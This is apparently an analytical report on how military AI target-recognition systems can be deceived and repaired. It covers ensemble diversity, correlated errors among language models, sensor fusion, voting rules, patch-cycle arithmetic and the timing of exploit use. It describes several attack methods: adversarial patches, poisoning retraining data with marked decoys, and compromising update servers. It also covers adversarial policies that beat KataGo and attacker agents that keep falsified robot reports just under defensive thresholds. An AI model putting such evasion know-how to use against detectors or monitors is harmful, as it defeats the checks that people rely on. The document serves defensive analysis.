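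DVERGE, a method by Yang and colleagues, trains each network in an ensemble to ignore the faint patterns that mislead the others. With two networks, A and B, the developer slightly alters a photograph of a dog so that A responds to it as it would to a ship, then trains B to label the altered photograph a dog. The developer does the same with A and B swapped, and repeats the process for every pair in the ensemble. Each network may still depend on different misleading patterns of its own.

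In a DVERGE ensemble of three networks, only 3 to 6 per cent of the attacks that fooled one network also fooled another, compared with 60 to 70 per cent for an earlier method called ADP. Yang and colleagues also tested the method of Kariyappa and Qureshi, which penalises similar gradients. For two of its three networks, more than 80 per cent of the attacks that fooled one also fooled the other, so the penalty evidently did not separate the networks' weaknesses as well as its designers intended.

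A low transfer rate between members can make an ensemble look safer than it is, because the rate covers only attacks designed against one network at a time. An attacker who has all the weights can use the gradient of the ensemble's combined output to search for a single alteration that fools enough members at once. Yang and colleagues tried this and describe their ensemble's resistance as "still quite low", and it was also low against large alterations designed without access to the weights. They expected this, since their method gives each network different weaknesses but doesn't remove them.

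Adding adversarial training made the ensemble more robust but less accurate on ordinary images. Against large white-box attacks, it was less robust than an ensemble that had received adversarial training alone.

These experiments are from 2019 and 2020 and used tiny images, so the percentages do not apply to a modern detector on a drone. They do suggest that an armed force should test a redundant system by attacking all its models together. If testers attack each model separately and find that few attacks transfer, they learn little about how the system would withstand an enemy who attacks all the models at once.

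### Shared errors among language models

Armed forces also use language models to summarise and check intelligence, and an analyst might ask several models to confirm the same claim. Recent studies suggest that agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks.

In *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) tested how well models infer the hidden intentions and habits of teammates, partly in the cooperative card game Hanabi. The error rate for a single observer was 32 per cent with GPT-5.4-mini and 11 per cent with the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5. The chance that all three observers misjudged the same teammate fell only from 16 to 9 per cent, whereas with independent errors it would have fallen from 3.4 to 0.15 per cent. The stronger model made far fewer mistakes, but all three observers shared most of those that remained.

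The three observers were copies of one model, so this result applies to identical units rather than to different designs. Beaumaster and Schrater also cite earlier research which found that when two different language models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more often.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked models from three companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and he concludes that the models behave like one forecaster with some added noise.

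That figure probably exaggerates how much the models have in common. Spiro calculates each error by subtracting the outcome, 0 or 1, from the forecast, and the outcome is the same for every model. Suppose two forecasters answered about 50 per cent to every question, with small independent variations. Both errors would be close to +0.5 whenever the event did not happen and −0.5 whenever it did, so their correlation would be close to 1 even though all the forecasters shared was not knowing the answers. A better sign of a shared weakness is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen. These models are also several generations old.

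Both studies show that models can be wrong together even when nobody induces the errors. An enemy who looks for shared mistakes should find more of them than chance produces. *One Attack to Fool Them All* describes altered images that transfer to frontier models, which is some direct evidence that deliberate attacks can also work against different companies' products.

### Different sensors

Three networks that analyse the same camera's picture all receive the same pixels, so a pattern that an enemy paints on a vehicle reaches all three. Adding a second kind of sensor changes what the enemy has to build. Zhang and colleagues point out that a printed patch would not fool a radar or a receiver that detects radio signals.

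The Littlewood and Miller formula suggests why combining a camera with a radar should give more protection than using different software. Inputs are hard for a camera because of their colour and texture, and for a radar because of their shape and material. Changing a vehicle's colour has little effect on its radar echo, so the covariance between what is hard for each sensor may be close to zero.

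The correlation between the failures of different systems may even be negative. A corner reflector is a cheap metal device that bounces radar pulses straight back, producing a bright spot in the radar image. When Zhang and colleagues added simulated reflectors to images of vehicles, a radar detector's combined score for finding and identifying the vehicles fell from 57 to 32. But the bright spot also draws attention to the location and could prompt the force to send a camera.

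The RAND study argues for combining sensors, but its experiments tested attacks on cameras, radar and voice recognition separately. They didn't measure how often one deception defeats two kinds of sensor.

An enemy can also combine deceptions, for example by building a dummy launcher with the right shape, covering it with metal and putting a radio transmitter inside. This costs more than a wooden dummy, and that extra cost is the main benefit of using several sensors against decoys. Concealment may stay cheap, since a vehicle parked in a tunnel with its radio off escapes the camera, the radar and the receiver. An enemy can also wait for darkness or cloud, when an ordinary camera is of little use and the force has fewer sensors to compare.

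Different sensors may also feed the same software, as they did in the self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car had a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The pedestrian was crossing the road with a bicycle. In the 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software changed its classification of her at least six times. Each time, it discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

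Zhang and colleagues use the crash as an example of how majority voting can fail, since two of the three sensor systems did not detect the pedestrian correctly. By their own account, however, the car seems to have relied on whichever sensor was reporting a detection, without combining them. The crash is better evidence of a weak point in the processing that the sensors shared. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and official investigators reported that this would have prevented the collision. Zhang and colleagues recommend a similar design for military systems, in which software follows each object over time and matches new detections to it, instead of counting votes at each moment.

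### Any, majority or all

A force with several detectors must decide how many must agree before the system reports a target. An "any" rule requires only one, a majority rule requires more than half, and an "all" rule requires every detector. Requiring a human to approve a classifier's detections is also an "all" rule, since both the human and the classifier must identify the target.

Suppose three detectors, one of them a camera, make independent errors. Each misses 10 per cent of real targets and mistakes 10 per cent of harmless objects for targets. The enemy then finds a way to deceive only the camera, so that it misses 90 per cent of concealed vehicles or accepts 90 per cent of decoys as targets. The other two detectors work as before.

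| Rule | Targets missed, no deception | Harmless objects reported, no deception | Targets missed, camera deceived | Decoys reported, camera deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 0.1% | 27.1% | 0.9% | 91.9% |
| Majority | 2.8% | 2.8% | 17.2% | 17.2% |
| All | 27.1% | 0.1% | 91.9% | 0.9% |

To hide a vehicle, an enemy has to deceive all three detectors under the "any" rule, two under the majority rule and only one under the "all" rule. The order is reversed for a decoy, where the enemy has to deceive only one detector under the "any" rule. No rule is best against both, and the majority rule is a compromise, but it makes about six times as many errors when the camera is deceived as when it is not.

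Harmless objects usually far outnumber targets, so the "any" rule produces many false alarms. For every 10,000 harmless objects examined, it produces 2,710, compared with 280 under the majority rule and 10 under the "all" rule. A force could use different rules at different stages, sending a drone for a closer look when any detector reports a target but firing only when all of them agree. An enemy would then find it hard to hide from the search, but could still prevent the attack by deceiving one detector.

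Shared errors change these figures, sometimes for the better. If the three detectors always make the same mistakes, every rule misses 10 per cent of targets and reports 10 per cent of harmless objects. Compared with independent errors, this raises missed targets from 0.1 to 10 per cent under the "any" rule, but cuts them from 27.1 to 10 per cent under the "all" rule. Beaumaster and Schrater make the same point more generally: shared errors do harm when one unit should cover for another, and help when a single error is enough to cause a failure. A force that relies on the "any" rule to find hidden vehicles therefore has the most to lose if its detectors share a weakness.

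Disagreement between programs can also serve as a warning. The Airbus A310 airliner uses two different programs to control the slats and flaps on its wings, and the system disconnects if their outputs differ too much, because the crew can land without it. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals in Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Both systems have a safe response to disagreement. An air-defence battery may not, since holding fire is dangerous if an apparent missile is real. The warning also depends on the programs failing separately, because they will still agree if an enemy causes the same error in both.

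## Whether fast software updates can keep up with deception

If an enemy finds an input that fools every detector a force has, the force must repair its models or stop relying on them. Defenders of autonomy expect quick repairs, because developers can send a retrained model to every unit within hours. But someone must first notice the deception, and the enemy will look for a new exploit once the old one stops working.

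### RAND's response cycle

Zhang and colleagues base their response cycle on the OODA loop, a model of combat in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts, and the faster side gains an advantage. In their version, a force first has to notice that an enemy is fooling one of its AI systems. They call the time this takes "highly variable", because it depends on luck, how often people make spot checks and whether statistical alerts pick up the change. The force then needs days to weeks to devise a software patch, another countermeasure or new tactics. Deploying the response takes hours for software, but weeks if people need training.

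These are rough estimates. Zhang and colleagues add that once a force has detected an attack, updating a model against that specific attack is often trivial. The update may not protect the model against the enemy's next attack.

### How long a system stays exposed

Let D, P and F be the number of days a force needs to detect an exploit, patch the model and field the patch. Let I be the number of days after that before the enemy's next exploit works. A full cycle lasts D + P + F + I days, and the system is vulnerable for the first D + P + F of them, so:

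share of time exposed = (D + P + F) / (D + P + F + I)

| Case | D | P | F | I | Share exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 3 | 2 | 30 | 33% |
| Patch ready in one day | 10 | 1 | 2 | 30 | 30% |
| Patching and fielding take no time | 10 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 25% |
| Detection takes half as long | 5 | 3 | 2 | 30 | 25% |
| People need three weeks of training | 10 | 3 | 21 | 30 | 53% |
| Next exploit takes twice as long | 10 | 3 | 2 | 60 | 20% |

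Halving the time it takes to detect a deception helps as much as patching the software and fielding the update instantly. A day saved at any step has the same effect, but the most days can usually be saved in detection, which is also the only step that can go on indefinitely.

The days before detection also do more harm than the days spent waiting for a patch, because a unit that knows its model is failing can switch to a fallback, if it has one. In the starting case, a unit that switches is deceived for 10 days in every 45, or 22 per cent of the time, and works without the model for another 11 per cent.

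If the times vary from one exploit to the next, the formula still gives the long-run share as long as D, P, F and I are averages. Suppose a force notices nine exploits out of ten after 2 days and the tenth after 82. The average is 10 days, so the system is still exposed a third of the time, even though the force may believe it always catches a deception within 2 days.

The formula treats the system as useless while exposed and sound the rest of the time. It also assumes the enemy has only one exploit at a time. An enemy who develops the next exploit while the current one still works can make I very short, and if he always has another ready, the system is always exposed.

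### Why a hidden target raises no alarm

A force usually discovers a failure through its consequences. Photographs taken after a strike may show that a missile hit a wooden decoy tank, and an observer may see a shell land in the wrong place after jamming sends it off course. But when a classifier overlooks a real tank, the force sees no sign of the error until the tank attacks or someone finds it by other means.

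In the earlier example, a reviewer who checked 500 random unflagged images a day had a 69 per cent chance of discovering the concealment each day, so detection would take about a day and a half on average. Reducing D from 10 days to 1.5 in the starting case would cut the share of time exposed from 33 to 18 per cent. However, the reviewer would have to check 500 mostly empty images every day, even during months when nobody is hiding anything.

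### Repairs that worked

The best experimental evidence for quick repair comes from a RAND test in which simulated corner reflectors cut a radar detector's score from 57 to 32. The reflectors were only one foot (30 centimetres) wide and sat at the centre of each vehicle. After Zhang and colleagues retrained the detector to cope with them, its score rose to 56.

The test covered only one round of attack and repair. Zhang and colleagues did not try larger reflectors against the retrained detector, and they expect that a large enough one would hide the scene completely. Retraining could not counter that, because a model can only learn to use information that the radar received.

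The Maven programme is an example from ordinary use. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps and software companies developed the Maven Smart System together in 90-day cycles of development, testing, feedback and release, timed to coincide with military exercises. Once, soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, and the developers worked with them to improve it across different conditions.

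Probasco attributes this speed more to organisation than to technology. Developers had direct access to the soldiers, contracts set goals instead of fixed requirements, and a contractor could bring in new companies and drop others. A force without these arrangements might have to hold each patch until the next scheduled release. If releases came every 90 days, patches would wait 45 days on average, which would raise the share of time exposed in the starting case to 66 per cent.

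Updating software to handle weather is easier than updating it to handle an enemy's deception, because weather doesn't change in response to a patch. Soldiers also know when the weather has changed, and the organisers of an exercise know where they put the practice targets, so a missed target is easy to notice.

### Attack and repair in the game of Go

The most thorough study of repeatedly updating a system to resist deception concerns the board game Go. Two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and either can capture a group of the other's stones by surrounding it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any person. It combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves, and more search makes it stronger but slower.

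In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy and could run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the weights. The first attack they found tricked KataGo into passing its turn too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After they added a rule against early passing, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

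They then repeated the training and found a different attack. The new attacker induced KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. Amateurs can beat this attacker, because it plays Go badly and wins only by exploiting this weakness in KataGo. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90 per cent of the time without a computer's help.

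In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version. Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it began winning again with a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

| KataGo's defence | Attack found afterwards | Attacker's wins | KataGo's search steps per move |
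|---|---|---|---|
| None | Trick into passing early | 99.9% | none |
| Rule against early passing | Capture of a ring | 95.7% | 4,096 |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | Variant of the ring | 47% | 4,096 |
| More such training, to December 2023 | Another variant | 65% | 4,096 |
| New attacks added to training, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 56% | 65,536 |

More search gives partial protection. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary, reports that the attacker that won 65 per cent of games against the December 2023 version won only 27 per cent when KataGo searched 16 times as much. But the developers had fixed the weakness only for the kinds of ring that KataGo had already encountered. The variants look much alike to a person, and a novice who has learned the trick can defend against all of them.

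Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of this contest, each time training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training a new attacker against the repaired KataGo. With a modest amount of search, each repaired version usually beat all earlier attackers, but most new attackers beat the version they had trained against and the versions before it. The side that had moved last usually won, so the share of time KataGo was exposed depended on how quickly each side could answer the other, as in the formula.

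Nine rounds made KataGo harder to beat but did not make it safe. The last attacker still won 42 per cent of games when KataGo searched 65,536 steps per move. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker that had not trained against the intermediate versions. It won 81 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 steps, but only 4 per cent at 4,096.

The amounts of computing involved give some support to both sides of the dispute. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them, so a defender who knows about an attack can answer it with comparatively little. But the fresh attacker needed less than 5 per cent of the computing that had gone into the defended program, and the last of the nine attackers needed 26 per cent. The fresh attacker was winning more than 60 per cent of games at 256 steps after 500 days of computing on a single V100, a chip from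 2017, which a hundred such chips could do in five days.

Wang and colleagues found that in the games KataGo lost, its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before it lost the ring of stones. A statistical alert based on falling confidence would usually have come too late.

Go differs from war in some ways that help the defender and others that help the attacker. Tseng and colleagues point out that Go should favour the defender, because KataGo is already much better than any person, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the program trains by playing an opponent. A military image classifier has none of these advantages. But the attackers in Go could practise against a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked, while an enemy in war would need to capture a drone or build a good imitation of its model to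 do the same. If the force updated its software often, the enemy would be practising against an old version. Tseng and colleagues suggest updating a system while attackers are still learning to beat it, but they did not test this.

*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a more recent experiment, in which software agents took turns attacking and defending a humanoid robot's controls. When the defenders limited how fast the robot could plausibly report progress, an attacker falsified the reports at a rate just below that limit. When they set a threshold for errors in the motion sensor, another attacker kept its false readings under it. Attacks disrupted 30 of 40 runs without a defence. In 90 further runs that tested those successful attacks against defences, the robot reached its goal only 11 times.

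### Jamming and repair in Ukraine

The best-documented repairs from the war in Ukraine involve satellite navigation, not machine learning. Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers to its target by GPS. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E (2014), measured its reliability at 97 per cent in an operational test. According to confidential Ukrainian assessments obtained by The Washington Post, Russian jamming cut the share of shells that hit their targets from more than half in early 2023 to less than 10 per cent several months later. Kyiv Post, summarising reporting by the New York Times, gives hit rates of 55 per cent in January and 6 per cent in August, based on nearly 3,000 shells.

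The exact size of the fall is uncertain. Ukrainian crews fired far fewer shells in the later months, and nobody observed where many of them landed. Kyiv Post adds that crews may have skipped steps in programming the shells or entered inaccurate coordinates. Guided shells from other countries, including some that do not use GPS, also became less effective, so GPS jamming may not be the whole explanation.

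The cost figures do not quite match the hit rates either. The assessments reportedly put the cost of each successful strike at $300,000 in January and $1.9 million in August, when in the worst case one shell in 19 hit its target. The August figures imply a price of about $100,000 per shell. At that price, $300,000 per successful strike would mean that one shell in three hit its target, not 55 per cent. Even so, Ukrainian crews stopped using the shell, partly because it took so long to program, and the United States stopped supplying it.

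A senior American defence official told The Washington Post that the Pentagon and manufacturers had sometimes provided solutions within hours or days, but gave no examples. A Ukrainian official, however, said that Washington never responded to the feedback on Excalibur.

Changes to hardware have taken years. The U.S. Army has been upgrading Excalibur and has developed an anti-jam version of its Precision Guidance Kit, which improves the accuracy of ordinary shells. It planned to field the new kit in 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, about three years after Excalibur's hit rate fell. Army Times' *General Atomics awarded US Army contract for extended-range artillery round* describes a new shell that is meant to stay accurate without GPS and that the Army hopes to have in initial service by fiscal year 2030.

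The cycle was faster for the JDAM, an American bomb that also uses GPS. Ukraine began using it in February 2023, and its hit rate fell within weeks under jamming. The United States and the manufacturers delivered improved guidance systems in May. Russia then stepped up its jamming, and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. The repair took roughly two months, and Russia needed about two more to weaken its effect. By the formula, the bombs would have been exposed about half the time. In practice they remained useful, and hit their targets more than 60 per cent of the time for much of the year.

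Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, said in 2024 that a new weapon in Ukraine works at its best for about two weeks before countermeasures appear, and that a radio lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacing. If a force takes 15 days to respond, as in the starting case, it is exposed 52 per cent of the time with an interval of two weeks and 14 per cent with an interval of 90 days. Patt's figures are widely quoted, but they are one analyst's round numbers, and an enemy might take more or less time to defeat a drone's image classifier.

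Developers could probably repair a neural network faster than the comparison with Excalibur suggests, since they can send a drone a new file but may have to replace a shell's electronics. The network's failures are probably also harder to notice than the comparison suggests, because observers can see a shell miss but not a tank that their classifier has overlooked.

Ukraine often coped by switching weapons or tactics instead of waiting for a repair. Officials told The Washington Post that the British Storm Shadow missile suffered less from jamming because it has two other ways of navigating, one of which compares the ground with a stored map. Ukrainian forces also used drones to attack known jammers before firing guided rockets, and their command asked for older, unguided rockets. Nearly 90 per cent of American GBU-39 bombs hit their targets, but Ukraine had received the first only in November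 2023, at most about five months before the assessments ended. The officials expected weapons that still worked to lose their effectiveness within a year.

### What haste costs

A force can shorten P, the time needed to produce a patch, by testing less. If a model fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives p ≈ 3/n, so n tests without a failure rule out higher failure rates with about 95 per cent confidence. A team that runs 500 tests a day without a failure can rule out rates above about 0.2 per cent after three days, but only those above about 0.6 per cent after one day. The result applies only to the kinds of input that the team tested.

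Less testing makes a patch more likely to break something that used to work, which developers call a regression. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Updating more often also raises the risk. If each update has a 2 per cent chance of causing a serious regression, a force that updates four times a year has an 8 per cent chance of at least one that year, while a force that updates weekly has a 65 per cent chance.

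The robot experiment may contain an example of defences contributing to failures. In 30 of the runs with defences, the matching attack on the undefended robot had done no harm, yet the defended robot reached its goal in only 14 of those runs. The defences may have interfered with the robot, or the attackers may have designed their attacks in these runs to exploit the defences.

Any new fault in an update also reaches every unit that installs it. A force can limit the damage by sending each update to a tenth of its drones and watching them for a few days before updating the others. But this lengthens F, the time needed to field the patch, for most of the fleet.

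The system that delivers updates is a target too. In June 2017, attackers spread the NotPetya malware through the update servers of M.E.Doc, an accounting program widely used in Ukraine. An enemy who gained similar access to a drone fleet's update servers could install a model that fails to detect his vehicles. Digital signatures let a drone reject files that did not come from the developer, but they do not help if the enemy has broken into the developer's systems. Jamming can also block updates to the units closest to the enemy, which probably need them most.

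Some developers hope to avoid the delay by building systems that keep learning in service. In *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* (Homeland Security Newswire, 2026), Ayeza Areej, a researcher at the Centre for Aerospace and Security Studies in Islamabad, argues against relying on this approach. Testers certify a system's behaviour at one point in time, so their approval means less once that behaviour changes. An enemy can also use camouflage, decoys and electronic warfare to shape the data the system learns from. Areej offers no experimental evidence, and she notes that the autonomous drones recently reported in Ukraine are not examples of weapons that adapt to battlefield data.

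The earlier example of red stars painted on tanks shows how such an attack could work. An enemy could put a distinctive mark on its wooden decoys and let the other side discover that they are fake. A model retrained on images of the decoys may learn that the mark means "not a tank", and the enemy could then paint it on real tanks. The enemy needs no access to the developer's computers, because the other side collects and labels the misleading images itself.

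An enemy who plants data in a model's training set may not need much of it. KataGo's developers made it resist the original ring attack by starting well under 1 per cent of its training games from special positions. A small share of well-chosen data can evidently change a model's behaviour a great deal, and an enemy could exploit this as well as a defender. Checking new data before training on it reduces the risk but takes time.

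### When updating is enough

By the formula, a system is exposed for no more than a tenth of the time only if the whole response, from the first deception to the fielded patch, takes no more than a ninth of I. If the enemy needs 90 days to find a new exploit, the force has 10 days to respond. It has a little over three days if the enemy needs 30, and about a day and a half if the enemy needs two weeks. Zhang and colleagues allow days to weeks for devising the patch alone, so the last two deadlines are unrealistic for most attacks.

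A force can also try to slow the enemy down by keeping its model and training images secret and by training against a wide range of attacks instead of only the most recent one. In the Go experiments, making the defended program search four times as much increased the effort needed to beat it slightly more than fourfold, but the defender had to do the extra search in every game.

Updating is likely to be enough when failures are easy to see, each one does little harm and the war lasts long enough for many repairs. Decoys that draw fire from cheap drones are one example. The unit loses some munitions, sees the wreckage and adds pictures of the decoys to the training data. Updating also works better when one patch blocks a whole type of attack, as the rule against early passing did in Go.

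Fast patching is much less likely to be enough against concealment, because the force may never learn that it needs a patch. It also cannot make up for a single failure that does irreversible harm, such as shooting down an airliner. In a short campaign, the long-run share of time exposed is a poor guide to the risk. If a force needs 15 days to respond and the enemy saves a new exploit for the first day of a 10-day campaign, the patch will arrive after the campaign has ended.

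## Weaknesses kept secret until war begins

An enemy who finds a working exploit in peacetime has to decide when to use it. Suppose he has a paint pattern that hides his vehicles from another country's drones. Using it in a border dispute gains him little, and the other side may notice, photograph the pattern and retrain its model. If he keeps it secret, he can use it on the first day of a war against every drone that shares the weakness, before any patch can arrive.

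A good record in peacetime is therefore poor evidence of how a system will perform when war begins. Let q be the chance that the enemy has an exploit, and u the chance that he would have used it by now if he had one. After years without a failure, the chance that he has one is:

q′ = q(1 − u) / (1 − qu)

If there is a 30 per cent chance that an enemy has an exploit, and a 90 per cent chance that it would have used one in peacetime, years without an attack reduce the chance that it has one to about 4 per cent. If the enemy would certainly save the exploit for war, the chance stays at 30 per cent, however long the peace lasts. Exercises have the same limitation unless the opposing team searches for exploits as hard as a real enemy would.

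### When an exploit is worth using

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model this decision for hacking, but the reasoning fits any exploit that may stop working once its owner uses it. The owner decides once a year, and the decision depends on these quantities:

- Stealth, S, is the chance that the exploit will still work next year if he uses it now.
- Persistence, P, is the chance that it will still work next year if he doesn't.
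- The stakes, s, are what he would gain by using it this year. He knows this year's stakes, but for later years he knows only how likely each level is.
- The discount rate, w, is what a gain of 1 next year is worth today, typically about 0.9.

His best policy is to wait until the stakes reach some threshold, T. If G(T) is the average gain in the years when they do, the exploit's value, V, is:

V = Pr(s ≥ T)·[G(T) + wSV] + [1 − Pr(s ≥ T)]·wPV

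The first half covers years in which he uses the exploit, collects the gain and may be able to use it again. The second half covers years in which he waits and hopes that it survives. Solving for V gives:

V = Pr(s ≥ T)·G(T) / [(1 − wP) + Pr(s ≥ T)·w(P − S)]

The owner chooses the T that makes V largest. Axelrod and Iliev illustrate this with stakes set by the roll of a six-sided die, and with stealth at half of persistence. If an unused exploit is certain to survive, the owner should wait for a 4 or higher. If it has only a 40 per cent chance of surviving the year, the owner should use it at once, even on a 1. Waiting is most valuable when rare events, such as wars, matter far more than ordinary ones.

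### An exploit against a target-recognition model

Suppose an enemy can fool the model on a fleet of drones. In any year there is an 80 per cent chance of quiet, a 15 per cent chance of a crisis and a 5 per cent chance of war. Using the exploit would gain the enemy 1 in a quiet year, 10 in a crisis and 100 in a war. Each time the defender retrains the model, an unused exploit has a 90 per cent chance of surviving (P). If the enemy uses it, there is also a 75 per cent chance that the defender notices and fixes the weakness, so its chance of surviving (S) is a quarter of P. The discount rate is 0.9.

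| How often the defender retrains | Persistence | Value if saved for war | Value if used in a crisis or war | Value if used at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a year | 0.90 | **22.7** | 20.9 | 9.2 |
| Every three months | 0.66 | 11.6 | **13.1** | 8.6 |
| Every month | 0.28 | 6.6 | **8.3** | 7.8 |
| Every week | 0.004 | 5.0 | 6.5 | **7.3** |

More frequent retraining makes the exploit less valuable and gives the enemy a reason to use it sooner. This usually helps the defender, who would rather discover a weakness in a quiet year than in a war. The chance that war begins while a saved exploit still works is about one in three with annual retraining and 7 per cent with monthly retraining. But retraining every three months or every month also makes a crisis, rather than war, the enemy's best time to use the exploit, and blinding a neighbour's drones in a crisis could start the war.

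The 90 per cent survival rate is an assumption, and the results depend heavily on it. If an exploit survives each retraining 99 per cent of the time, it has a 59 per cent chance of lasting a year even with weekly retraining, and the enemy should wait for a crisis. A defender who keeps retraining on the same kind of images may barely affect the weakness.

Stealth matters as much as persistence, and concealment is usually stealthier than decoys. If the defender had only a 10 per cent chance of noticing an exploit, the enemy would do better to use it in crises as well as in war, even if the defender retrained its system every year. If the defender never noticed, the enemy would lose nothing by using it every year. A force that has detected no exploits may therefore face an enemy who is saving a decoy pattern for war, or one who is already hiding from it.

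Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. It relied on four undisclosed software flaws, and a fix for any of them might have disabled it, so its persistence was low. But it escaped detection for 17 months, so its stealth was high. The model favours using such a weapon early, as the attackers apparently did. By contrast, Axelrod and Iliev think China acted too soon in 2010, when it stopped exporting rare earths during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in other suppliers, and China could not use the same threat again.

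These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, because Axelrod and Iliev already knew what had happened when they estimated stealth and persistence. The model also leaves out the defender's strategy. Axelrod and Iliev do warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what they see when the stakes are low, since an attacker may be waiting until the stakes are higher.

### Window

By 1942, British scientists knew that strips of metal foil, cut to about half the wavelength of a German radar, would fill its screen with false echoes. They called the method Window. Bomber Command waited more than a year to use it, largely because British leaders feared that Germany would copy it and bomb Britain while British radar was jammed. German engineers had already developed the same method, which they called Düppel, and Hermann Göring, who commanded the German air force, restricted work on it for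 the same reason.

Britain first used Window on the night of 24 July 1943, when 791 bombers set out for Hamburg and 12 (1.5 per cent) failed to return. Losses in the preceding months' raids on the Ruhr had averaged 4.7 per cent. In three more big raids on Hamburg over the next nine nights, losses rose to 2.2, 3.6 and 4.1 per cent, though a thunderstorm contributed to the last figure. German fighters had begun hunting by eye over the burning city instead of following directions from ground radar stations. Germany later introduced a night-fighter radar with a longer wavelength, which existing Window strips did not affect. The British learned how to jam it only after a German crew landed in England by mistake in July 1944.

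Window was most effective on the first night, which fits the argument for holding an exploit back. Using an exploit also teaches the enemy to use it, which gave the British a reason for delay that Axelrod and Iliev's basic formula leaves out. An exploit's owner can account for this by subtracting the expected harm from G(T). The same concern applies to machine learning if both sides train similar detectors, because a pattern that blinds one side's drones may also blind the other's.

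Because of Göring's restrictions, Germany had done little to prepare for an attack on a radar weakness it already knew about. Similarly, a force that hides an exploit from its own developers for fear of a leak may leave the same weakness in its own models.

### Wartime reserve modes

Defenders can also keep secrets, and many military radars have frequencies or pulse patterns that their operators avoid using in peacetime so that an enemy cannot record the signals and program jammers against them. The American armed forces call these wartime reserve modes. Unfamiliar signals helped air defenses in the war of October 1973, although they came from a new weapon, the Soviet SA-6 missile, rather than a reserve mode. Israeli aircraft could not effectively jam the missile's guidance, which contributed to the loss of dozens of aircraft in the first days.

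A force could do something similar with software by training a separate model and loading it onto its drones only when war begins. An exploit that an enemy had designed by watching the drones in peacetime would then work only if it transferred to the wartime model. RAND's experiment with shelved models suggests that it often would.

The crews would also have no experience with the reserve model. In *Article Review 145* (Holmes, 2020), a naval strategist argues that a secret weapon is likely to underperform if its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. This objection applies to secret exploits as well as secret defences.

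### How long secret software flaws last

The best evidence on how long secret flaws last comes from ordinary software. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 RAND study by Ablon and Bogart, examined more than 200 zero-day flaws, which are flaws that the software's maker does not know about and so has had no time to fix. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure. About a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted roughly a decade or more (The Intercept, 2017). Neither severe flaws nor flaws in widely available programs disappeared sooner than others.

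Outsiders seldom found the same flaws. They had discovered about 5.7 per cent of a given stockpile after a year, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. According to Ablon's slides for the Black Hat security conference, this percentage depends heavily on the period examined, and was below 1 per cent over the first 90 days.

If a flaw has the same chance of disclosure every year, an average life of 6.9 years corresponds to a persistence of e^(−1/6.9), or about 0.87. In the drone example, the enemy should save an exploit for war whenever persistence is above about 0.83, so a flaw with RAND's average life would be worth saving.

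The RAND figures may be too high. Logan Brown of Exodus, which sells exploits, told Motherboard that the exploits he had seen lasted closer to one year on average, and three at most. At a one-year average, persistence is about 0.37, and the enemy in the example should use the exploit in a crisis. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that RAND's sample was small and possibly unusual. In addition, RAND counted flaws that became public, but a rival intelligence agency that found the same flaw would probably keep it secret.

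### Whether the owner can be sure his exploit will work

Someone with a software exploit can usually get a copy of the program and test the exploit on it repeatedly. An adversarial pattern is harder to test, because armed forces don't sell their target-recognition models to their enemies. Zhang and colleagues judged many attacks on such models infeasible because they require too much knowledge of the target. An attacker also can't work out from a model's code why a pattern should succeed, because the internal workings of a learned model are opaque, as RAND's *The AI Threat Landscape* (2026) explains.

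An attacker can test an adversarial pattern on stand-in models. If it fools ten out of ten, he can be 95 per cent confident that it would fool at least 74 per cent of similar models. That holds only if the real model resembles the stand-ins as closely as they resemble one another, which he cannot check. Even full knowledge of the model may not be enough. Printed patches that RAND designed to fool particular detectors failed against those same detectors in the desert.

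An attack that depends on the exploit is therefore a gamble. Suppose that the attacker gains g if the exploit works and loses l if it fails. He should attack only if the chance that it works is greater than:

l / (g + l)

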